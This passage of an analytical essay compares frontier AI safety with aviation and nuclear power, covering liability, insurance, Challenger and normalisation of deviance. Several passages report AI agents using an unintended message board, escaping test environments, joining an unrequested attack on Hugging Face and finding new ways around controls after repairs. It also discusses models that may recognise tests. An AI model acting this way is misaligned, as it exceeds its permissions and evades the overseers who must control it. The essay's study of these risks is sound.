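This also complicates shared liability. If rivals pay only after the responsible company has lost everything, that company has the strongest reason to be careful beforehand, but once an accident happens it also has the strongest reason to gamble. Friedman considers letting rivals contribute earlier, through loans that the company must repay. The loans could keep the company from becoming desperate, but a company that expects a rescue may be less careful to begin with. A regulator that could stop new releases while a large claim is pending would reduce the temptation to gamble without promising the company money.

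### Would compulsory insurance help?

Insurance premiums can make a company pay for a risk in advance. Suppose the law required the $5 billion developer to insure the whole $200 billion, and the insurer charged a premium equal to the average loss. The premium would be about $2 billion with the basic precautions and $200 million with the comprehensive ones. The company would save money by choosing the comprehensive set, which is also best for society.

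Partial insurance would also help. Under strict liability, just over $3 billion of cover would be enough to make the advanced set the company's cheapest choice, but getting the company to choose the comprehensive set would take about $32.5 billion. By comparison, private liability cover for an American nuclear site is $500 million.

Insurers have little reason to offer such large amounts of coverage for AI. They have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. They also rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, whereas one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Friedman treats commercial insurance against AI catastrophes as a future possibility.

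He suggests that developers could insure each other, as many large American law firms do. Members that met basic safety standards would get basic cover, and those that did more could buy extra. Such a group would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer, but it would still have trouble paying for a catastrophe that cost more than its members could afford together.

The insurer also has to know which precautions a company takes. Otherwise it will charge careful and careless companies the same premium, and the $5 billion developer will go back to the basic set of precautions. Compulsory insurance could then make safety worse, because the insurer would pay for accidents that the company previously had some reason to prevent. A requirement to insure would therefore need to include inspections, or at least give the insurer a right to inspect.

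Even with these limits, requiring developers to carry a few billion dollars of insurance seems worthwhile. It would pay for accidents that a small developer could not afford but the insurance market could, and it would give insurers a financial reason to examine the developer's tests. However, developers still would not pay the full cost of risking a catastrophe.

### Making directors pay

If the people who choose a company's precautions were personally liable, they might buy more safety than its shareholders would want, because they would be spending mostly other people's money. For example, an executive might own 1% of the $5 billion developer and have another $500 million of personal wealth. Moving from the basic to the comprehensive precautions costs the company $190 million, of which the executive bears about $1.9 million. If a catastrophe would take all the executive's personal wealth,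 the move also reduces the executive's expected losses by about $4.5 million (0.9% of $500 million), which is a good reason to favor it.

A founder who owns 10% of the company would bear $19 million of the extra cost and would probably not choose the comprehensive set. An executive with little personal wealth would have little to lose. Both could ignore the threat if the company or an insurer agreed to pay on their behalf, so the law would have to forbid such agreements, at least for reckless decisions.

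Under Ramakrishnan's narrower proposal for personal liability, directors could protect themselves by hiring independent experts to look for the danger, while still keeping the basic precautions. But the experts would then have told them in a report that the remaining chance of catastrophe was 1%, and the directors would find it much harder to say later that they had not known.

Directors who face ruin may gamble, just as a company can. After a disaster, they might hide evidence or rush out a new product to save themselves. The threat of ruin works best before anything has gone wrong, when hiring an evaluator or delaying a release still costs little compared with losing a fortune.

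The effect of a licensing rule would not depend on how much the developer could pay after a catastrophe. If a regulator could refuse to let the $5 billion developer run or release its model without the comprehensive precautions, the company would have to spend the $200 million or give up the project. The regulator would still need to know that those precautions worked.

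## Do the lessons of aviation and nuclear power carry over to frontier AI?

Many lessons from aviation and nuclear power apply to the accidents that AI developers have had so far, which involved dismissed alarms and badly isolated tests. The lessons apply less well to a model that looks for ways around its safeguards, because aircraft and reactors don't do that. Safety researchers also disagree about what to learn from the older industries. Some doubt that any organisation can run a complicated and dangerous technology for decades without a disaster.

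### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that one step triggers the next so quickly that there is little time to recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetabling error can wait a few days to be fixed. A nuclear reactor, such as the one in the Three Mile Island accident, is both complex and tightly coupled.

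Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Nobody can foresee every way a complex system will fail, so the people running it need freedom to improvise. But improvising is dangerous when events move fast, so a tightly coupled system needs staff who follow rehearsed procedures exactly. An organisation can't easily manage both ways. Extra safety devices may not help either, because each one adds new ways for parts to interact. Perrow concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were not worth the risk.

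Other researchers were more hopeful. They studied a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations because they seldom had serious accidents. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an informal set of notes on this research, points out that many of a carrier's crew are about 20 years old and have had little training. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described five habits that such organisations share:

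- They pay attention to small failures and close calls, which they treat as signs of a fault.
- They distrust simple explanations.
- They watch what is happening now and don't assume that the plan is working.
- They keep spare people and resources to recover from surprises.
- In a crisis, they let the person who knows most decide, whatever that person's rank.

The last habit offers a way around the problem Perrow raised, because a crew can follow strict procedures on an ordinary day and hand authority to an expert when something unusual happens.

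But researchers chose these organisations because they had few accidents, so the habits may not be the reason for their success. A better test is whether an organisation becomes safer after adopting them. The same notes describe a hospital programme after which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Their author found this hard to believe. The result is open to doubt because the hospital counted departures from its standard of care that harmed patients, so the total depended on what staff reported and how reviewers classified it.

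The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls, which officials often explained away. The arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the more optimistic theory, but if good habits explained that record, Sagan should have found few close calls and quick learning from each.

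In January 1968, for example, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. The plane had been circling to watch an early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken radar link from a Soviet attack. This backup created a new way to start a war by mistake, because if a bomb had exploded and destroyed the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the plane at once, just as they expected to in an attack.

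Sagan thought the evidence favoured Perrow. According to Barkett and colleagues' summary, he argued that political pressure and bureaucratic interests make such dangers worse. Still, the weapons at Thule did not produce a nuclear explosion, and a defender of high reliability theory could say that enough safeguards worked. Neither theory predicts how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period cannot refute either. Looking for close calls inside an apparently safe organisation, as Sagan did, is more informative than looking at its accident record.

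### Which theory fits AI development?

AI development is complex in Perrow's sense. In 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a message board that nobody had meant them to have. But the events before the attack on Hugging Face were not tightly coupled. About six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the attack, and staff could have stopped the tests at any time.

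That summer's accident therefore looks more like a failure of the habits Weick and Sutcliffe described than like one of Perrow's unavoidable accidents. Responders interpreted an ambiguous alarm as the normal behavior of a hacking test. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* describes a similar practice at NASA before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA sorted glitches into known ones, called "in-family", and new ones. People classed the damage to Columbia as a maintenance problem with its tiles and so underestimated it.

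Future accidents could fit Perrow's theory better. Agents work faster than people, and a developer that lets them run more of its research will have less time to notice a problem and step in.

Some of the habits may also be hard to transfer. Air traffic controllers and carrier crews do roughly the same job every day and find out quickly when they make a mistake, while AI researchers are trying to build something new. The notes suggest that designing new aircraft would be a closer comparison than operating them, but include no study of it. Letting the expert decide is also awkward, because the engineer who knows a model best may have little experience of thinking about how it could go wrong.

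### How NASA got used to a warning

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but hot gas eroded them on several flights. The shuttle returned safely each time, and NASA gradually accepted some erosion as normal.

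Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, thought NASA had its reasoning backwards. When gas burned a third of the way through a ring, NASA called this a safety factor of three. A safety factor is spare strength in a part that works as intended, but this part was already failing. *Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft test engineer for the OECD's AI policy website, quotes Feynman's complaint that "the acceptance and success of these flights is taken as evidence of safety".

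On 27 January 1986, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the rings might fail in the freezing weather. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and its managers objected. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to show that launching was dangerous, whereas earlier the people who wanted to launch would have had to show that it was safe. The engineers could not prove the danger because no shuttle had flown in such cold.

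NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. The first loss, Challenger, came on the 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 67.5 all along, NASA had about a 70% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss (0.985²⁴ ≈ 0.70), so those flights were poor evidence for the managers' figure.

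Vaughan thought that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Other accounts of corporate disasters assume an "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the consequences of breaking a rule and decides that it is worth it. The difference matters for legal liability because a larger fine may deter someone who knows they are taking a risk, but has little effect on someone who believes there is no risk.

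*Reflections on safety* contrasts NASA with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight. The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963 after losing the USS Thresher, and has not lost a certified submarine since. The USS Scorpion sank in 1968, but the Navy had let it sail without certification because of schedule pressure. This record is encouraging, though submarine losses are too rare for it to prove much. SUBSAFE also concentrates on things an inspector can examine, such as welds and valves, and nobody yet knows how to inspect an AI model that way.

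### Do AI companies show the same pattern?

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind normalisation of deviance and argue that all four operate in frontier AI companies. The table gives an example of each from the disasters they studied.

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | After several delays to Challenger, people urging caution had to prove the danger | Safety tests can delay a release, so the people who want more of them have to win the argument |
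| False assurance from past success | Every shuttle that returned made the next launch easier to approve | A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes both the model and the tests look sound |
| Structural secrecy, in which information gets lost between departments although nobody hides it | Operators at Three Mile Island handled odd readings informally, so nobody analysed them | Safety researchers may find a problem that never influences the people deciding on a release |
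| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX | Developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and enforce the results |

They think AI is worse because it combines mechanisms that earlier disasters mainly illustrated one at a time. AI companies are also much younger. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, whereas none of the leading AI companies is much more than ten years old. AI has no mature standard to depart from, so whatever companies usually do becomes the standard.

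The evidence for these claims is uneven. OpenAI has admitted that managers responsible for incidents did not know how important the agents' message board was, which is a clear example of information getting lost. It is much harder to show that years of harmless releases have made a company careless, because outsiders rarely see how the company made its decisions.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. They also admit that they have no "smoking gun" for AI. Researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, which is consistent with drift but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

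Barkett and colleagues also concede several differences. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. AI companies also employ large safety teams and talk openly about risk, which NASA, Boeing and the nuclear regulator did much less at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk does not prevent drift if the pressures stay the same, though they accept that this is easier to assert than to verify. Their paper also treats companies and governments as if they faced the same pressures, when in fact the pressures differ.

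They do suggest a test. Researchers could collect every version of each company's safety framework and note whether each change made it stricter or looser. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitors' releases if they are drifting. If they are drifting, clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does should also become more firmly established. Companies already publish these documents, so researchers could begin now. The test would miss any drift in how staff apply a rule whose wording stays the same.

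### Comparing the three industries

| | Airlines | American nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does feedback arrive? | Daily, from tens of millions of flights a year | Often for small faults, almost never for meltdowns | Often for small misbehaviour, not yet for a catastrophe |
| How well do people understand failures? | Well, since investigators can usually explain a crash | Fairly well, from settled physics and tested parts | Poorly, because developers can't fully explain their models' behaviour |
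| Do staff share the danger? | Pilots fly with their passengers | Operators work beside the reactor | Rarely, as most harm so far has fallen on outsiders |
| How fast do designs change? | Over decades | Over decades | Every few months |
| How many firms compete? | Many airlines, but only two dominant makers of large airliners | About 20 companies that sell the same product, electricity | A handful, racing to build the most capable model |
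| Does one firm's accident cost its rivals? | Sometimes, if it frightens passengers or grounds a type of aircraft | Yes, through shared liability and public opposition | Hardly at all in money, somewhat in political attention |
| Can the system work around its controls? | No, although hijackers can | No, although saboteurs can | Yes |

The speed of change in AI makes most of the other differences worse. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches at OpenAI, which came about three and a half months apart on average. An airline can spend years learning the faults of one type of aircraft, but an AI developer may already be selling a model's successor by the time it understands the model's faults.

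Past success can also mislead people when the product changes. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing defended the flight control software on the 737 MAX by pointing to its good record on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. A developer that trusts a new model because its predecessor behaved well would make the same mistake.

AI companies have much more to gain from being first than nuclear companies do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One models a technology race and finds that safety work can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to release less mature systems sooner. The danger is particularly great when the competitors are closely matched.

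Another study in the review, on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, found that more complex technology takes more trust to share because each side risks revealing something sensitive. AI companies would face this problem if they inspected each other as nuclear companies do through INPO. An expert who can judge how well a rival contains its models would probably also learn how it trains them.

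AI companies share some of the political consequences of each other's accidents, but not the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes how, after the incidents of 2026, the White House called in the heads of the biggest AI companies, and six companies promised to "self-police", including Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips. But a voluntary promise costs AI companies far less than the $158 million per reactor that nuclear companies could owe after someone else's accident, so it gives them less reason to watch their rivals.

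The largest difference between frontier AI and the older industries is that an AI system can work around its controls. If engineers block one path, the system may look for another, which leaking coolant in a reactor cannot do. OpenAI's agents found a new way out the day after staff had finished repairs and restarted the tests. Developers therefore cannot treat several safeguards as independent barriers, because an agent may look for a weakness they share. Aviation security and computer security have long dealt with human opponents who behave like this, so developers may have more to learn from those fields than from reactor maintenance.

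Hatz argues that an analogy between two very different technologies can still be useful, because it can supply concepts, show which policies would fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That seems right, and the comparison between nuclear power and AI is useful in this way. INPO's system relies on shared costs and few trade secrets, so a similar body for AI would need another source of pressure, such as a regulator or compulsory insurance.

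### Why a safety culture may be harder to build in AI

David Manheim, who studies AI risk, supports a safety culture in AI but expects several obstacles. One is that people in the industry disagree about what the risks are. Everyone at an airline agrees that crashes must be avoided, whereas one AI researcher may worry about biased decisions, another about human extinction, and a third may think both fears are exaggerated. A company cannot easily prioritize safety if its staff mean different things by the word.

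AI staff also get few reminders of the danger in their daily work. A pilot who skips a check could die, but most of the risks that worry AI researchers are rare, lie in the future or would affect other people. Older industries reinforce their safety culture with routines such as checklists and emergency drills. These work well for familiar dangers, but Manheim doubts that they suit many of the risks from AI.

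AI companies also inherited a tradition of openness from universities, in a field where few people think about the harm their research might do. They took a preference for moving fast and fixing things later from technology start-ups. Neither habit suits dangerous work, and a culture is hard to change once established. People who care about safety can change it, but Manheim thought companies were not hiring with that in mind, and Robinson later made a similar complaint about OpenAI.

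Manheim also argued that airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals put safety ahead of profit because a safety problem would halt their operations. This overstates the case somewhat, since Boeing did not put safety first with the 737 MAX, and hospitals keep working despite errors that kill patients. But a regulator can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor, which makes safety a condition of doing business, whereas AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to stop.

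Manheim's argument about remote risks has weakened since he made it in 2023. AI agents have broken into real companies, so staff can learn from incidents they remember. Drills on escaped agents could provide some of the missing routine. He saw promise in audits and in red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. But he expected audits to turn into box-ticking at companies that do not care about safety.

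Imposing rules quickly could make matters worse. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* warns that people learn to ignore rules that slow them down for no good reason. It suggests separating the rules that matter from those that exist to protect the company from blame. A regulator can enforce a rule that staff think is pointless, but enforcing it will not make them care about safety.

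### Can the industry learn from its near misses?

In 2026, AI companies had a set of serious failures that apparently killed nobody. Older industries often had no such warnings before their worst accidents. In aviation, near misses like these are valuable because they reveal weaknesses while doing little harm. But they can also reassure people. NASA had many warnings about its O-rings and took each safe landing as a sign that the design was adequate. The break-in at Hugging Face will make AI safer only if developers conclude that they were lucky, rather than that the damage was manageable.

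Companies can organise quickly after an accident, as nuclear companies did when they founded INPO in the same year as Three Mile Island. But most of the improvement in the plants' reliability took about 20 years, and regulation and new equipment helped. AI companies would replace their models many times in that period.

Much of what went wrong in 2026 was ordinary, though, and ordinary safety engineering could have prevented it. An automatic check would have found that Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI researchers too often treat their technology as so new that they must reinvent safety. In their view, safety depends on how people, software and incentives interact, which other industries have studied for decades.

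Jeffrey Snover makes a similar argument in a blog post described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), where he is a fellow. He thinks people who talk about "AI safety" mistake one component for the whole system, and he advises building safe systems instead of waiting for AI itself to be safe. Hospitals, for example, cannot employ nurses who never make mistakes, so they buy feeding tubes that do not fit into IV lines.

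This is good advice for the systems in use today, but it is less reassuring when a component may understand the system around it and try to escape. The designer of a test environment has to foresee the plans of an agent that may be better at hacking than the designer is, which is a different problem from foreseeing a tired nurse's mistakes with a feeding tube.

### Is alignment a problem that careful work can solve?

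Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, but he does not think that would be enough. In an interview that thezvi quotes, he called alignment a scientific problem, not an engineering one, because "we don't know how" to solve it, however many people and resources a company assigns to it.

Careful operation works when people know what safe operation looks like. A pilot's checklist can include the position of the flaps because engineers know which position is safe and the pilot can see it. Nobody can write an equivalent entry for a model's motives. A model might behave well in every test because it shares its developer's aims or because it recognises the tests, and a careful team can run those tests perfectly without learning which explanation is true.

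Thezvi agrees with Robinson about the missing science. He also thinks the ordinary safety practices Robinson recommends would have suited the models of early 2026, but would not be enough for an AI much more intelligent than people.

Other researchers think the problem is becoming manageable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in March 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

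They are optimistic for several reasons. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models seem to learn to understand human values from it. Progress has also been gradual, so researchers can correct the faults of one model before they build the next. Garriga-Alonso argues that new models are unlikely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, partly because they cost so much to build, and that people will therefore survive those models' early failures. Researchers can also create misaligned models on purpose in small experiments to see which remedies work.

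If this is right, AI can become safer much as aviation did, through repeated failure and repair, but only if each failure is visible and small enough to recover from. Robinson warns that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown. Barkett and colleagues add that investigators could explain Challenger and Three Mile Island, but might not be able to work out what happened in a large enough AI disaster.

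Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, holds a position between these two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. So some of the disagreement is about how far success with today's models will carry over to more capable ones. Vaughan's study of Challenger is a reason for caution, since NASA also relied on a good record when conditions changed.

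Garriga-Alonso, Dalrymple and Hubinger gave these opinions before the attack of July 2026, which offers some support to both optimists and pessimists. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, which is hard to reconcile with the view that current models are well aligned. But people survived this failure and could study it, as the optimists had predicted.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* suggests that the dispute makes little difference to policy, because companies need strict regulation whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI or comes from reckless teams. Much of what developers should do now, such as isolating their tests and acting on alarms, is the same in either case, but the decision to build a more capable model depends on which explanation is right. A developer that has become careful can go ahead if the problem is carelessness, but should wait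 if the science is missing, because even the most careful developer cannot then show that the new model would be safe.

Barkett and colleagues propose that a model should move to the next stage of its release only if there is positive evidence that it is safe, and that the people with the power to stop the release should not answer to those who want to ship the model. This rule would reverse the burden of proof that Challenger's engineers faced. To cover internal tests, developers would also have to apply the rule before training or running a more capable model. Someone would still have to decide what counts as evidence of safety, and researchers do not yet have a good answer for a model that may behave differently when nobody is watching.
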